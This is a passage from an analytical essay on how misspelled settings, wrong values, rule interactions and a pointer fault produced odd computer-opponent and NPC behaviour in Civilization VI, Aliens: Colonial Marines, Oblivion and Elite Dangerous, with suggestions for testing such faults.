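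Some players had asked for a change like this. They had complained that the computer neglected science, while people won by building a Campus, the science district, in every city. One contributor to Infixo's thread argued that the real problem was that the game's rules rewarded this strategy too much. The designers had written the computer's leaders to build a balanced mix of districts, and the contributor thought they should have made the Campus less rewarding instead of making every leader copy the players, though that would have been a much bigger job than changing a few lines in a file.

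### A typo or a decision?

PCGamesN and many players blamed the April 2021 update, but the value of 150 is older. In *AI improvements*, salty mud asked what people thought of the September 2020 patch. One reply quoted the line with that value, and another player predicted that the computer would soon focus exclusively on science. DizzKneeLand33 later compared the final file with a copy from October 2020 and found that the additions were the two lines favouring particular districts. The combination of these lines with the older value may explain why complaints grew after April.

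DizzKneeLand33 suspected that the 150 was a 15 with an extra zero. The value for science in the next era, the Medieval, is 15, and the other Classical values are 15 or 20. But the official notes for September 2020, posted by Laurana Kanan (2020), in *[NFP] Byzantium & Gaul Pack (September 2020)*, list an improvement to the AI's "desire for Science and building districts", so Firaxis did mean to raise the value of science. The line was new, though, so a 15 would have raised it too, and the notes don't show how large an increase the developers wanted. Infixo suggested a value between 30 and 50.

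Firaxis didn't reply when PCGamesN asked about the change. In late 2022, after another update had left it in place, the player Noble Zarkon concluded that it must be deliberate and released *AI Sensible Science Mod* to undo it. Another player objected that Firaxis had also left obvious bugs unfixed, so leaving the change in place didn't prove it was deliberate.

The official fix came on 15 December 2022, more than two years after the line first appeared. 2K's *Civilization VI Update Notes* (2023) state that the AI will "no longer bias towards science to the detriment of all other yields" and mention bankruptcy and disbanded units as effects of the old behaviour. Players in *[LP] Leader Pass Pack 2* (2022) soon reported more joint wars against them, though they knew about the fix and may have been looking for a difference.

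The reversal is good evidence of a specification error, since the publisher described the setting's results as a problem to fix. It isn't enough to tell whether somebody typed an extra zero or chose 150 without foreseeing what it would do. The file's change history might settle that if it included the value the designers had asked for.

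## Misspelled names that switched settings off

The program used the science value of 150, whether or not that number was a typing error. A typing error in a setting's name can keep the program from finding the value at all. Players of *Civilization VI* had run into this problem three years before the complaints about science, and a modder had reported a similar one in the shooter *Aliens: Colonial Marines* (2013).

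A settings file is mostly a list of names and their values. The program finds each value by searching the list for its exact name. If nothing matches, many programs use a default value without showing an error message, so a misspelled entry has no effect.

Suppose a designer gives the invented scholar her science weight of 5 but types the name as SCEINCE. The program searches for SCIENCE, finds nothing and uses the default. If the default is 1, the library's score drops from 20 to 4, and she builds the market, which still scores 15. If the default is 4, the library scores 16 and she builds it as before. The same typo can change a character's behavior or have no visible effect, depending on how far the default is from the intended value.

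Silent defaults let designers and modders write down only what makes a leader unusual, but the program treats a misspelled setting exactly like one left out on purpose. Some programs are stricter about some names. In Unciv, an open-source remake of *Civilization V*, a missing building name crashes the game but a missing promotion name doesn't, according to *Common mistakes in Unciv Modding* (2026). A crash is annoying, but the modder learns straight away that something is wrong.

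A misspelled name is a specification error, because the written settings are wrong even though the designer chose the right number. Someone reading the file to work out the expected behaviour on paper can easily miss the error, since people tend to see the intended word.

### "YEILD" in Civilization VI

In March 2018, news spread that a modder called Straight White Shark, who posted on the Something Awful forums, had found five rows in *Civilization VI*'s data files with "YEILD" where the program expected "YIELD". AltChar's *Civilization VI's AI shortcomings were down to a spelling mistake* (2018) prints one row in full, which gives production a value of 25 in a list called DefaultYieldBias. The other four cover science, culture, gold and faith, the resource that leaders spend on religion. Together, the rows were meant to set the computer's starting priorities. PCGamesN describes the intended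 order as production first, gold close behind, then science and culture, and faith last.

The program used none of these values. The row for faith had the same misspelling as the others, so the leaders also lost the setting that kept faith at the bottom of the list. PCGamesN suggests that they started out treating faith and production as equally important. Players quoted by Kotaku thought that leaders became obsessed with religion because they had no default values for other important things, but that explanation leaves out the lost setting for faith.

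The typo probably had little effect on any single decision. Suppose these values are percentages, as Infixo explained for the later science setting, and a leader can build either a shrine that brings in 10 faith or a workshop that brings in some production. Ignoring faith's own value, if production is worth 25% more than normal, the leader picks the workshop when it yields more than 8, since 8 × 1.25 = 10. Without the bonus, the workshop has to yield more than 10. The typo therefore changes the choice only when the workshop yields between 8 and 10.

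Small differences could still have built up over a match. A player posted a later copy of the game's strategy file in the discussion of FearSunn's *AI Strategy Conditions Fix* (2018), a mod for the same game. In that copy, a leader can start pursuing a religious victory once it has founded a religion and has one city that produces faith well. Faith is then worth another 75% to that leader. A few extra early shrines might have pushed some leaders into a religious strategy and left others almost unchanged. This is only a guess from the file, but it could be tested by running automated matches with and without the typo and counting how many leaders adopt the strategy.

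### Broken or minor?

Straight White Shark ran three automated games of 151 turns and concluded that correcting the spelling changed the leaders' priorities. Tyler Wilde of PC Gamer then confirmed this with his own tests. Digital Trends reported that in otherwise identical automated games, Pedro II of Brazil produced far less faith over 100 turns with the corrected file.

This is fairly good evidence that the typo mattered, because nobody's playing style could affect the result, the game counts faith, and the change was in the direction expected from the intended priorities. It is weaker evidence of how much the typo mattered, because a hundred turns is less than a third of the length of MrRadar's matches, and a leader who collects less faith doesn't necessarily play better.

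Firaxis told PC Gamer that the bug had "a minor impact on AI behavior" and promised a fix. Some coverage was much more dramatic. Mike Cook, whose tweet helped spread the discovery, wrote that the AI had been "completely broken on release", and eTeknix's *Civilisation VI AI May Be Broken Due To A Typo* repeated the claim more cautiously. AltChar wrote that the error had turned some leaders into "religious fanatics".

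"Completely broken" is hard to defend, because the program still had other priorities to work from. PCGamesN reported that the misspelling occurred nowhere else in the code, and a player editing the strategy file before the official fix found a separate list of yields for the Classical era. Digital Trends pointed out that the typo might have arrived in an update after the game's 2016 release. But Firaxis gave no figures to support "minor", and a developer has an obvious reason to play down an embarrassing mistake. Its statement could also be true of the leaders' behaviour as a whole even if a few of them collected far too much faith.

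The official fix came in the spring 2018 update, which players were discussing by 10 May. Civilization Support's *Patch Notes* (2018) thank the community forums for reporting problems with "yield priorities and era strategies". The update also changed how the computer evaluates joint wars, attacks cities and chooses governments, so anyone who found the opponents better afterwards couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the corrected spelling. The mod players released in March was a cleaner test because it corrected only the misspelled names.

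### "Teather" in Aliens: Colonial Marines

The xenomorphs, the monsters of the *Alien* films, are cunning hunters, but in the game *Aliens: Colonial Marines* they ran in circles, fell off walls and got stuck on the ceiling, according to PC Gamer's original review. KitGuru's *Aliens Colonial Marines Xenomorph AI broken due to a simple spelling mistake* (2018) reports that James Dickinson, who was making a mod to overhaul the game, found the spelling mistake, a possible cause, in October 2017. The gaming press picked it up the following July, after a post on the ResetEra forum.

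A line in PecanEngine.ini, one of the game's configuration files, is meant to replace a piece of code called AttachXenoToTether with another whenever the game would use it. The replacement should apparently be AttachPawnToTether, but the line has "AttachPawnToTeather". The line names code instead of setting a number, so if the program can't find the replacement, the alien loses a whole routine rather than just a preference.

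Engadget's *Did a single typo screw up the AI in 'Aliens* quotes Dickinson's explanation that the original piece of code is basically empty, while its replacement controls how aliens patrol, adjust their positions and divide up an area. Each alien is attached to a "tether", a zone that defines where it fights and where the exits are. During combat, the program can move an alien to another tether, perhaps one behind the player, so that it attacks from the side or stops bunching up with the others. Dickinson thought the misspelled name made these moves fail.

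Dickinson added that this was "inferred opinion", because he could see only bits of the code. HotHardware's *Game Over Man! Aliens* repeats the story without that warning, saying that the typo leaves the aliens with no commands at all and that they can walk right past the player without attacking. But a 2013 review that Engadget quotes complains that the aliens simply leapt or rushed at the player, so they must have been following some instructions. A failure to switch zones also wouldn't obviously explain why an alien got stuck on the ceiling.

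PC Gamer (*All this time, Aliens*) and Game Informer (Cork, 2018, *Xenos In Aliens*) each tried the game before and after correcting the word and published the results.

| Trial | With "Teather" | With "Tether" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PC Gamer | sluggish aliens that wandered about and were easy to shake off | more aggressive, better at tracking the player, and more direct in their approach |
| Game Informer | aliens that sprinted at characters | more aware of their surroundings, and used cover when attacking |

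Both testers thought the aliens had improved, but they described almost opposite changes. PC Gamer's tester found that the aliens had become more direct, while Game Informer's found that they had been too direct before. Both accounts could be accurate if the testers played different parts of the game. Or each tester may have expected better aliens and noticed whatever fitted that expectation. Both knew which version they were playing and had already read Dickinson's explanation.

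PC Gamer's tester found the change less noticeable in some situations and wrote that it was hard to judge, just from playing, how much of the clumsiness came from the typo. TechPowerUp reported that the aliens still got confused after the fix, though less often. Engadget asked Gearbox, the developer, whether the line worked as Dickinson described, but had no answer when it published. TechRaptor asked Gearbox and Sega, the publisher, the same question.

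The misspelling is certain, since anyone with the game can open the file and read it. Correcting it probably has some effect, because several people noticed more active aliens afterwards. But the evidence doesn't support the popular claim that a single letter ruined the game's AI.

### How to run the trial blind

A better trial would hide the version from the player. An assistant would prepare two copies of the game that differ only in that one letter, choose between them at random before each session and keep a private record. The player would start every session from the same point on the same level. Someone else, who also didn't know the version, would then watch the recordings and count events that everyone had agreed on beforehand:

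- the time from an alien's appearance to its first attack
- the share of attacks that come from the side or from behind
- the number of times an alien gets stuck

The trial would need to hide the version from both the player and the person who counts, because a player who expects cleverer aliens may retreat sooner or guard a corner, and the aliens will respond to that. It would also need enough encounters to make luck an unlikely explanation for any difference.

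Counting these events separately would help answer PC Gamer's question about how much of the clumsiness came from the typo. If the aliens in the corrected copy attacked from behind more often but got stuck just as often, the typo would explain some of the aliens' poor tactics but not their trouble with walls and ceilings.

A third copy, with the line deleted, would test Dickinson's explanation. If the original code really is empty, the aliens should behave the same way with the line deleted as with it misspelled. If they behaved better, the original code must be doing something.

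*Civilization VI* is easier to test because the computer can play all sides and the game keeps totals of faith, science and gold. A tester could run dozens of pairs of matches overnight, one match in each pair with the typo and one without, and compare the totals for every leader instead of only for Pedro II.

### Checking names and checking behaviour

Either studio could have caught its misspelling by having a program check every name against a list of valid names. The *Civilization* series already had part of such a check in *Civilization V*, where tables that involve yields declare that each yield name refers to an entry in a master table, as the modding guide *DLL* explains. A database can use this declaration to reject a name like "YEILD_PRODUCTION", or at least to print a warning.

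The preferences of *Civilization VI*'s leaders are a little harder to check. In the strategy file from FearSunn's thread, a single column holds the names of yields, technologies, districts and other things, so there is no single table to compare them with. But the file also gives each list a type, such as "Yields" or "Technologies", so a checking program could look up the type and then compare each name with the valid names of that type.

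This wouldn't catch a valid name in the wrong place. FearSunn found that the computer's strategy for the Medieval era had the condition "Is Classical", which belongs to the previous era. FearSunn concluded that the leaders never detected that they had reached the Medieval era. Read literally, though, the condition could have switched on their medieval priorities one era too early. FearSunn also found that no strategy used MedievalSettlements, a list of settlement preferences with valid names and values. The spring update corrected the condition but left the list unused, as FearSunn told players on the mod's Steam page.

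Finding errors like these requires testing behaviour. The tester changes one setting to an extreme value, runs a few automated matches and checks whether the leaders respond. If they build the same things as before when production is worth six times as much, the setting probably isn't connected to anything. A more realistic change, such as a 25% bonus, might have too small an effect to notice in a few matches. For a line without a number, like the one in PecanEngine.ini, the tester can delete it and see whether anything changes.

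| Error | Check against valid names | Test of behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "YEILD_PRODUCTION" | catches it | catches it |
| "AttachPawnToTeather" | catches it | catches it |
| "Is Classical" in the Medieval strategy | misses it | catches it if the tester also checks the era |
| MedievalSettlements, which no strategy uses | misses it | catches it |

Checking names takes much less work than testing behaviour, since a program can go through every file in seconds. In October 2021, more than three years after Firaxis corrected "YEILD", a player called Flactine found another misspelling in *Civilization VI*. *Another spelling error military engineers voice become like a warrior* traces the Military Engineer's odd voice in the Modern era and later to an art file that had "Modenr" instead of "Modern". To find this by testing behaviour, somebody would have had to play to the Modern era, select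 a Military Engineer and notice that it sounded like a warrior.

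## Traits, goals and other characters in Oblivion

In *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* (2006), a fantasy role-playing game by Bethesda Softworks, about a thousand NPCs eat, work, sleep and travel on their own schedules. Some of them steal food and die as a result. These characters get into trouble because of how a trait combines with a goal, the food nearby and the other characters in the room. Checking names and testing extreme values would not have caught most of the game's odd behaviour, because the names in the characters' data are valid and most of the numbers are ones a sensible designer could have chosen.

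Bethesda called the system Radiant AI. In answers to fans published in GameBanshee's *Elder Scrolls IV*, the developers described it as a global system that controls everything an NPC does, from where he spends the night to how he crosses a room to pick something up.

### Four values, a score and a goal

Game Informer's *The Elder Scrolls IV Oblivion* (2004), a magazine preview, listed four values Bethesda's staff could set for each character: aggression, energy level, confidence and social responsibility. In the finished game, each runs from 0 to 100. Players later documented them in Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *AI Button*, a guide to the game's editing program.

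| Value | What it controls | Documented effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggression | how readily the character starts a fight | at 5 or below, never starts one; at 0, won't fight even when attacked |
| Confidence | whether the character runs away from a fight | at 0, always flees; at 100, never does |
| Energy level | how often and how fast the character moves when wandering | no thresholds given |
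| Responsibility | whether the character commits crimes and reports them | at low values, steals; at 100, can report a crime with no guard nearby |

A separate score, disposition, measures how much one character likes another. The game displays it as a number from 0 to 100, but UESPWiki's *Oblivion:Disposition*, a page in a fan encyclopedia of the series, notes that the real value can go outside that range. Disposition changes during play, for instance when the player becomes famous.

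The third ingredient is the package, the editor's word for an instruction telling a character to do something, such as eat, wander or find an item. A package sets the goal but leaves much of the method open. Game Informer's example was a peasant who wants food. He will probably buy it if he has money. Otherwise he may hunt, which can get him into trouble for poaching, or steal, possibly from the player.

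Bethesda planned for theft from the start. Executive producer Todd Howard explained the aim in a pre-release interview, preserved on UESPWiki as *Oblivion Fan Interview*. In the previous game, *Morrowind*, a character named Fargoth sneaks out, steals a ring and hides it in a tree stump, and the developers had to write many special instructions to make him do it. They wanted Radiant AI to produce similar behavior without a script. Howard said it worked, but that players would miss what Fargoth was doing or find it very odd if nobody told them about it.

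### When dislike becomes a fight

Steve Meister, a programmer on the game, opens his developer diary, *To the Death, or to the Pain*, with a walk through a seedy part of town, where an ugly man suddenly decides that he doesn't like you. Meister suggests that the man may be drunk or just a bully. The game needs only two numbers to produce this behaviour. According to UESPWiki, an NPC attacks when his disposition towards somebody is more than five points below his aggression.

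An NPC attacks when its disposition toward someone is more than five points below its aggression, so an NPC with aggression 50 attacks anyone it likes less than 45. This margin also explains two other figures in the documentation. At aggression 5, an NPC never starts a fight, because its disposition would have to fall below 0, the bottom of the displayed scale. At aggression 106, it attacks everyone in sight, because its threshold is 101 and the displayed scale ends at 100. No NPC starts at 106, but a frenzy spell can raise one that high.

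The same aggression value can look like two different personalities, depending on how much the character likes the people around him. PC Gamer's *The king of Elder Scrolls meme videos wishes Bethesda still made NPCs* interviews Bacon_, who makes popular videos of the game, about a couple in the town of Chorrol. Rena Bruiant tells the player that she loves dogs while her husband Rimalus, behind her, kills their dog with a hammer. His aggression is 50 and hers is 5. PC Gamer adds that somebody forgot to put Rimalus in the "Bruiant Family" faction, the game's term for a group whose members side with each other.

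An aggression of 50 might be reasonable for a hot-tempered man who gets along with his own household. The missing faction seems to be the mistake, and like a misspelled name, it didn't stop the program from running. Adding the faction or lowering his aggression would probably have saved the dog. If Rimalus's disposition towards it was 40, for example, lowering his aggression to 45 would have been enough, because the rule requires a gap of more than five points.

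Bacon_'s other example takes much longer to develop. Ontus Vanin is slightly more aggressive than most people and dislikes members of the Mages Guild, more so as they rise in rank. Suppose his aggression is 20, so that he attacks when his disposition is below 15, and that his disposition towards the player starts at 40 and drops by 5 with each promotion. After five promotions it is 15, and he still doesn't attack. The sixth lowers it to 10, and he attacks the player in the street. A tester who plays a junior mage would never see this, and a player who does see it may have forgotten that Vanin had a reason to attack.

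Designers who want a particular character to attack the player can raise the character's aggression or lower its disposition towards the player. In UESPWiki's example, a guard's disposition towards the player is 80. A designer would have to raise his aggression to at least 86 to make him attack, and he would then attack everyone he likes less than 81, which could be the whole town. Lowering his disposition towards the player avoids that.

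### A stolen lunch

The most common crime in *Oblivion* is stealing food, which characters do when they have none. In April 2006, a modder asked how to create a character who steals food. The reply, on the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Talk:Basic NPC Creation Tutorial* page, was to remove any food the character carries, give him a package to search for some, and lower his responsibility. His class doesn't affect whether he steals, even if it is "Thief", but a class with high sneak skill makes him less likely to get caught.

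Some of Bethesda's own characters meet these conditions. One of them is Ohtimbar, a junior member of the Fighters Guild. In one of Bacon_'s videos, he is complaining to an innkeeper about harsh policing when he crouches, sneaks over to a nearby table, takes some food while its owner protests, and eats it as the conversation continues. His responsibility is 0. The sequence that can follow a theft like his goes roughly like this:

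1. The character's schedule tells him to eat, and he has no food.
2. The program looks for food and finds some that belongs to another person.
3. His responsibility is low enough for him to take it anyway.
4. Somebody notices, and he gets a bounty, a price on his head.
5. A guard comes to arrest him. NPCs can't go to jail, so he has to pay or resist.
6. If he doesn't have enough gold, he resists, and the guard may kill him.

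Each of these rules makes sense separately. Hungry people look for food, dishonest people take what isn't theirs, and guards deal with thieves. The fifth step is the harshest because the game has no punishment for NPCs between a fine and a fight, so a poor character can be killed for stealing a piece of bread.

Changing almost any part of the situation gives a different result:

| Change | Likely result |
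| --- | --- |
| He carries some bread | he eats it and commits no crime |
| Food without an owner is closer | he may eat that instead |
| His responsibility is 50 | he doesn't steal |
| Nobody sees the theft | he eats and goes on with his day |
| He has enough gold | he pays the fine and lives |

It is therefore hard to say which setting is wrong. Bacon_ thinks Ohtimbar's 0 is probably an accident. That may be right, since 0 is the lowest value on the scale and nothing else about Ohtimbar suggests a criminal, but a designer could also have wanted a shabby guildsman who steals.

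Shameer, a vineyard worker in Skingrad, has a responsibility of 30. The editor's documentation says that characters below 30 commit crimes, while UESPWiki's *Oblivion:Responsibility* says 30 or less. A PC Gamer writer watched Shameer steal a colleague's lunch in *Oblivion Remastered*, a newer version of the game, which supports the wiki's threshold. A designer who relied on the editor's documentation could have chosen 30 as the lowest value for an honest character and created a thief by mistake.

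Shameer also works among grapes that nobody owns. The notes for a fan-made patch, UESPWiki's *Oblivion Mod:Unofficial Oblivion Patch/NPCs*, treat it as a fault that he stole other people's food instead of eating those grapes, and that guards attacked him for it. Whoever placed him there may have assumed that a man in a vineyard would never go hungry, which would make this a specification error.

### One number with several jobs

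Responsibility is difficult to adjust because it affects much more than theft. Merchants with responsibility below 30 buy stolen goods. Characters with low responsibility like the player more as the player becomes infamous. They are also indifferent to crimes they witness, and one of their lines on seeing a theft is "it's none of my business".

According to UESPWiki's figures, a merchant needs a responsibility value below 30 to buy stolen goods, but every character at 30 or below steals what they need. No value therefore produces a merchant who deals in stolen goods but pays for his own food. A designer who wants that character has to prevent the theft in some other way, most simply by putting food in his inventory.

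The maximum responsibility value also causes problems. A character with responsibility 100 reports crimes at once, and UESPWiki notes that if the player kills such a character with a single blow from hiding, with no witnesses, the player still gets a bounty, as though the victim had reported the murder. Horses that have a responsibility value can report their own theft. Whoever wrote the rule that responsible characters report crimes presumably had only living people in mind.

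Checking the characters one at a time would miss many of these combinations. If each of 1,000 NPCs can have a different opinion of every other, there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 dispositions, without counting differences in packages, food or the time of day. Most of these pairs never meet, and a short program could pick out the risky cases. It could list everyone who has low responsibility, a package for eating and no food, or every pair who share a house but not a faction, where one has high aggression. Ohtimbar would probably be on the first list and Rimalus on the second.

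### The murdered skooma dealer

The best-known Radiant AI story comes from Emil Pagliarulo, a designer on the game, quoted in GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion*. In a quest for the Dark Brotherhood, a guild of assassins, the player can meet a merchant who sells a drug called skooma. During testing, the merchant was dead by the time the player reached him. Pagliarulo explained that addicts from the local skooma den had run out and were killing him for more.

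Something like the incident Pagliarulo described very probably happened. He is a good witness because he wrote the Dark Brotherhood quests, according to UESPWiki's *Emil Pagliarulo*, and the merchant's death was breaking his own work. He had some reason to make the system sound impressive, and he compared it to "a holodeck that's gone sentient". But he told the story as an example of why the developers had to tone their characters down, which would be an awkward thing to invent about a feature he was promoting.

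The addicts' motive is less certain than the merchant's death. The documented rules let a character steal an item he needs, but they don't describe killing the owner to get it. An earlier version of the program may have had a rule that allowed this, or the merchant may have died in a fight after an addict tried to steal the drug. A tester who arrived afterwards would find the merchant dead either way, but the developers could have watched the characters' decisions in a second run.

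The released game makes the murder unlikely. The addicts live in a locked cabin, and a merchant's stock is in a hidden container instead of on his person, so killing him wouldn't necessarily give anyone his skooma. Three other characters visit the den, and none of them has a package for finding the drug. They can't get through the locked door. Unless the player opens it, they stand outside drinking skooma and never reach the later part of their schedule that would send them home. Players disagree about whether these visitors lack a key or belong to the wrong faction.

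A modder can test whether the murder is possible by adapting the recipe for a food thief. The addict would need a goal of finding skooma, no skooma of his own and a responsibility of 0, and the merchant would need to carry a bottle. The modder could then repeat the trial with the bottle on a table, and again with the addict's responsibility at 100. If the addict attacked the merchant only when the merchant had the bottle, the released game could still produce the behaviour, and Pagliarulo's explanation would be more likely.

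A failure to reproduce the killing would mean much less, because the developers may have removed the rule that caused it. Pagliarulo said that they had deliberately reduced what characters would do. Even a successful trial would show only that the released rules can produce such a killing, since the modder would have supplied the goal that the addicts now lack. Somebody would need the test version of the game or the bug report to find out what caused the merchant's death in testing.

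### The rake and the hungry guard

Two other stories have much weaker support. The Escapist retold both in an article for the game's 15th anniversary. In the first, an NPC whose job was to rake leaves had no rake, so he murdered another NPC and took his. In other versions, one worker has a rake but needs a broom, and another has a broom but needs a rake. The Escapist names no developer as its source for the story and warns readers to be skeptical of some of these tales.

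The rake story has the same structure as Pagliarulo's, with a goal, a missing item and somebody else who owns one. It could describe a real test or be the skooma story with the details changed, and nothing in the retelling indicates which. Under the released game's documented rules, a gardener with low responsibility would steal the rake, but he would have no reason to start with murder.

In the second story, a hungry guard left his post to hunt. The other guards followed him, and the less responsible townspeople noticed that nobody was on duty and went on a thieving spree. The hunting fits the system well, since Game Informer's peasant also hunts when he needs food. The thieving spree is harder to reconcile with the documented rules. A character steals because he needs an item for something he is doing and his responsibility is low, whether or not a guard is nearby. If the guards left, thefts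 would go unpunished, but people wouldn't need any more food than before.

Bethesda may have had a rule about unguarded towns and removed it. A simpler possibility is that somebody saw several thefts go unpunished while the guards were away and thought the thieves had been waiting for their chance. Dill found that reviewers of *Kohan 2* similarly credited its computer opponents with plans.

The Escapist also reports that Meister confirmed the developers had to stop some NPCs from attacking each other. This fits Pagliarulo's account and supports the general picture of a rowdier game before release, but it isn't evidence for the stories about the rake and broom or the looted town. Both stories are unverified until someone finds a developer who described them, and the one about the hungry guard is more doubtful.

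### The unicorn among the minotaurs

In another popular story, a minotaur assigned to guard a unicorn kept trying to kill it. The released game does contain a unicorn in a grove surrounded by minotaurs, and the player can take on a quest to kill the unicorn. The reported fault is also what the combat rule would produce. According to UESPWiki, hostile creatures attack the player because they have high aggression and a low disposition. A designer who gave a minotaur those settings could easily forget that it might attack the unicorn too.

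The obvious fix is to put both animals in one faction, so that the minotaur can stay ferocious without attacking the unicorn. Rimalus shows what can happen when an aggressive character lacks a shared faction. Lowering the minotaur's aggression would also protect the unicorn, but it would make him a poor guard. The unicorn story is one of the more believable of these stories because the finished game's rules could produce it, but that doesn't show that it happened.

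Bruce Nesmith, the senior designer, did confirm a different surprise involving the same unicorn. He told the magazine PC Zone that the team had meant the unicorn always to be an opponent. But if the player kills the minotaurs one by one at a distance from it, the unicorn may stay out of the fight, and the player can then ride it, because the program treats it as a horse. Porter (2006), in *Tales from the Edge of Oblivion*, quotes Nesmith as saying that the team saw this in testing, liked it and kept it.

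The rideable unicorn therefore began as an accident and became a deliberate design choice before the game was released. Its settings need not have changed, so a tester would have been right to report it as a bug before the developers made that choice, but not afterwards.

*Oblivion* also has conflicts between NPCs that a designer intended from the beginning. PC Gamer's *Oblivion's forgotten goblin wars system which saw gobbos battling each other* describes how fights between goblin tribes across the map grew out of the design of a single quest. A player who sees goblins killing each other might reasonably report it as another case of unintended behavior from Radiant AI.

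### Repairing one character at a time

Bethesda toned its characters down, and players who make the unofficial patch have continued the work. Shameer no longer steals food. Chancellor Ocato, who governs the empire after the emperor's death, should no longer fight Baurus, one of the emperor's bodyguards. These small fixes change individual characters but not the general rules about hunger, crime and combat.

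The effects of a local repair are easy to predict. If a modder gives Shameer a loaf of bread, nobody else's behaviour is likely to change. If the modder lowered the threshold for theft from 30 to 10, Shameer would stop stealing, but so would any character the designers had made a thief by setting responsibility to 20. Ohtimbar, at 0, would still steal. With local repairs, though, someone has to find every case, because the next character with no food and low responsibility will behave as Shameer did.

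The unofficial patch also corrects a different kind of fault, one of execution. Characters with bows who got into a fight while asleep or getting ready for bed didn't equip any arrows, so they were helpless. No aggression or confidence value would account for this, but a player could easily have mistaken such an archer for a coward or a pacifist.

Players disagree about how much strange behaviour survived Bethesda's changes. The GamesBeat writer, who had played for more than 200 hours, thought the characters felt lobotomized and could recall only one unusual incident, a fight to the death between two archers in a forest. Bacon_ has filled a channel with incidents from the same game. Both can be right, because an ordinary player sees very little of what the characters do, while Bacon_ knows where to stand and when to start recording. If ten of the thousand NPCs are in view at any moment, the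 player sees about 1% of the population, and may miss a theft while looking at something else.

### Fewer settings in later games

Bethesda's later games use coarser scales for character traits. In *Skyrim* (2011), the next game in the series, aggression and morality (the new name for responsibility) each run only from 0 to 3, and disposition runs from −4 to 4. According to PC Gamer, NPCs in *Skyrim* seem unable to commit crimes of their own accord. Fallout Wiki's list of character settings for Bethesda's *Fallout* games describes responsibility as "Not used".

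The later editor also uses words where *Oblivion* used numbers. According to UESP's *AI Data Tab*, a character whose confidence is "Foolhardy" never flees, and one whose confidence is "Brave" flees only when severely outmatched. A separate setting controls whether the character helps nobody, only allies, or both allies and friends. A designer who picks "Brave" from a menu can read what it does, but one who typed 30 for Shameer had to know which side of a hidden threshold that number fell on.

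The fine scale also gave less control over theft than it appeared to. Responsibility has 101 possible values, but for the decision to steal they form only two groups, 0 to 30 and 31 to 100. Lowering a character's responsibility from 70 to 40 therefore makes him no more likely to steal, although a one-point drop from 31 to 30 makes him a thief. Replacing the scale with a few named levels loses little control over that decision, but it may lose some over others, such as when a character reports a crime.

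Nesmith, who became *Skyrim*'s lead designer, disputes that Radiant AI shrank. In FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an “enormous” investment* (2025), he says that *Skyrim* had more of it, but players noticed it less because it ran more smoothly. If the player kills somebody, a relative can take over the dead person's role in a quest. If the player drops an item, passers-by may fight over it, ask to keep it or sell it to a shopkeeper. Nesmith was defending his own work, and he offered his view that *Oblivion*'s quirks made the system noticeable "with or without evidence". But his examples concern the responses available to a character, while PC Gamer was counting the values that describe one, so the system could have gained responses while losing values.

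When the team began planning the new responses, Howard asked whether anyone had ideas that didn't involve murder. The responses could still go wrong. Nesmith remembers opponents in *Skyrim* who decided mid-fight that they needed a better weapon, ran to the treasure chest meant as the player's reward, and came back with what was inside. Once again, characters pursued a goal by taking something that belonged to someone else.

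## The Elite Dangerous superweapons, a data fault taken for intent

In *Elite Dangerous*, a space game by the British studio Frontier Developments, the program mixed up the data for different weapons, giving computer-controlled pilots weapons that destroyed players' ships in seconds. In June 2016, several gaming sites reported that the pilots had invented these superweapons and begun to hunt the players, but the pilots had neither designed nor chosen them.

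### A harder game and a strange one

Frontier released the update, The Engineers, in late May. It let players improve their ships' parts, including weapons, with help from specialists called engineers. According to Frontier's release notes, NPC ships could use modified parts too, and high-ranking NPCs had become better pilots. Players therefore expected tougher fights, but better piloting did not easily explain some of what they encountered.

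In the forum thread *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*, one player described losing a ship, which cost him 22 million credits. Its hull fell from 100% to 36% in two seconds and was destroyed within another ten. Another player had fought a single ship that fired five to seven balls of plasma at once. According to Eurogamer's *Elite* (2016), even experienced players no longer dared to fly anything except a combat ship or a very fast one.

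One player in the thread suspected an uninitialised variable, a value the program reads before anything has set it. Another thought somebody had typed a comma for a decimal point and turned a 3.250% increase in the rate of fire into 3,250%. A third argued that the computer had always cheated and that the update only made the cheating easier to see. Somebody objected to the first theory because a wrong rate of fire wouldn't explain why the ships could fire without stopping and never seemed to overheat or run out of power.

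On 31 May, Frontier removed almost all the modifications from NPC ships while it investigated. This took away upgrades the NPCs were meant to have and also made the strange weapons rarer. Both changes weakened the NPCs, so any players who survived longer afterwards couldn't tell which one had helped them.

### Twelve shots from a railgun

Mark Allen, a programmer on the game, explained the fault in the same thread. A players' forum copied his post on the evening of 1 June, in *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016). The fault involves a pointer, which is a stored address that the program follows to find a piece of data. It developed roughly like this:

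1. Each weapon has a block of 40 to 50 values, which cover everything from its range and rate of fire to how fast a beam fades. The weapon keeps a pointer to its block.
2. Before the update, the pointer always led to a standard block from the game's files. Allen changed the code so that it could also lead to a block built from a standard weapon plus its modifications.
3. When several people play together, one player's machine controls each NPC. If that player moves out of range, another player's machine takes over.
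4. During some of these handovers, the pointer ended up at a different weapon's block. Allen attributed this to a particular sequence of events, some performance optimisations and his own misunderstanding of a networking function.
5. The weapon then fired with some of its own data and some of the other weapon's.

Allen's example is a railgun whose pointer leads to the data for a slugshot, a weapon that fires 12 shots at once like a shotgun.

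| What the program works out | Whose data it uses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When to fire, and the ammunition, power and heat involved | slugshot | the same as for a slugshot |
| Number of shots | slugshot | 12 |
| Type of shot | railgun | railgun |

The ship therefore fires 12 railgun shots for the power and heat of one slugshot blast. This answers the objection about overheating, because the program did calculate heat, but for the slugshot instead of the railgun.

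Almost any two weapons could combine in this way. In testing, Allen saw cannons fire as fast as multi-cannons, and a huge plasma accelerator fire on every frame because it was using a beam laser's data. That would be 60 shots a second on a machine that draws 60 frames a second. A player who watched a video of another case estimated 50 plasma shots in five seconds, and said he was happy to fire two in that time.

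The extra shots could do damage or be only a visual effect, depending on which machine had the fault. Allen said that harmless shots were more common.

### Why the checks found nothing wrong

A wrong pointer often leads to meaningless data, which may crash the program or fail a sanity check (a test for impossible values). Here the pointer always led to a valid block of weapon data, so the checks passed.

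A check that rejected any weapon firing fewer than 1 or more than 20 shots at once would have accepted the slugshot's 12, and every other value in its block was also within limits. A check for odd combinations of values wouldn't have helped much either, because the game allows nearly all of them. Allen pointed out that a designer who wanted a laser shotgun could take a pulse laser and set its rounds per shot to 12.

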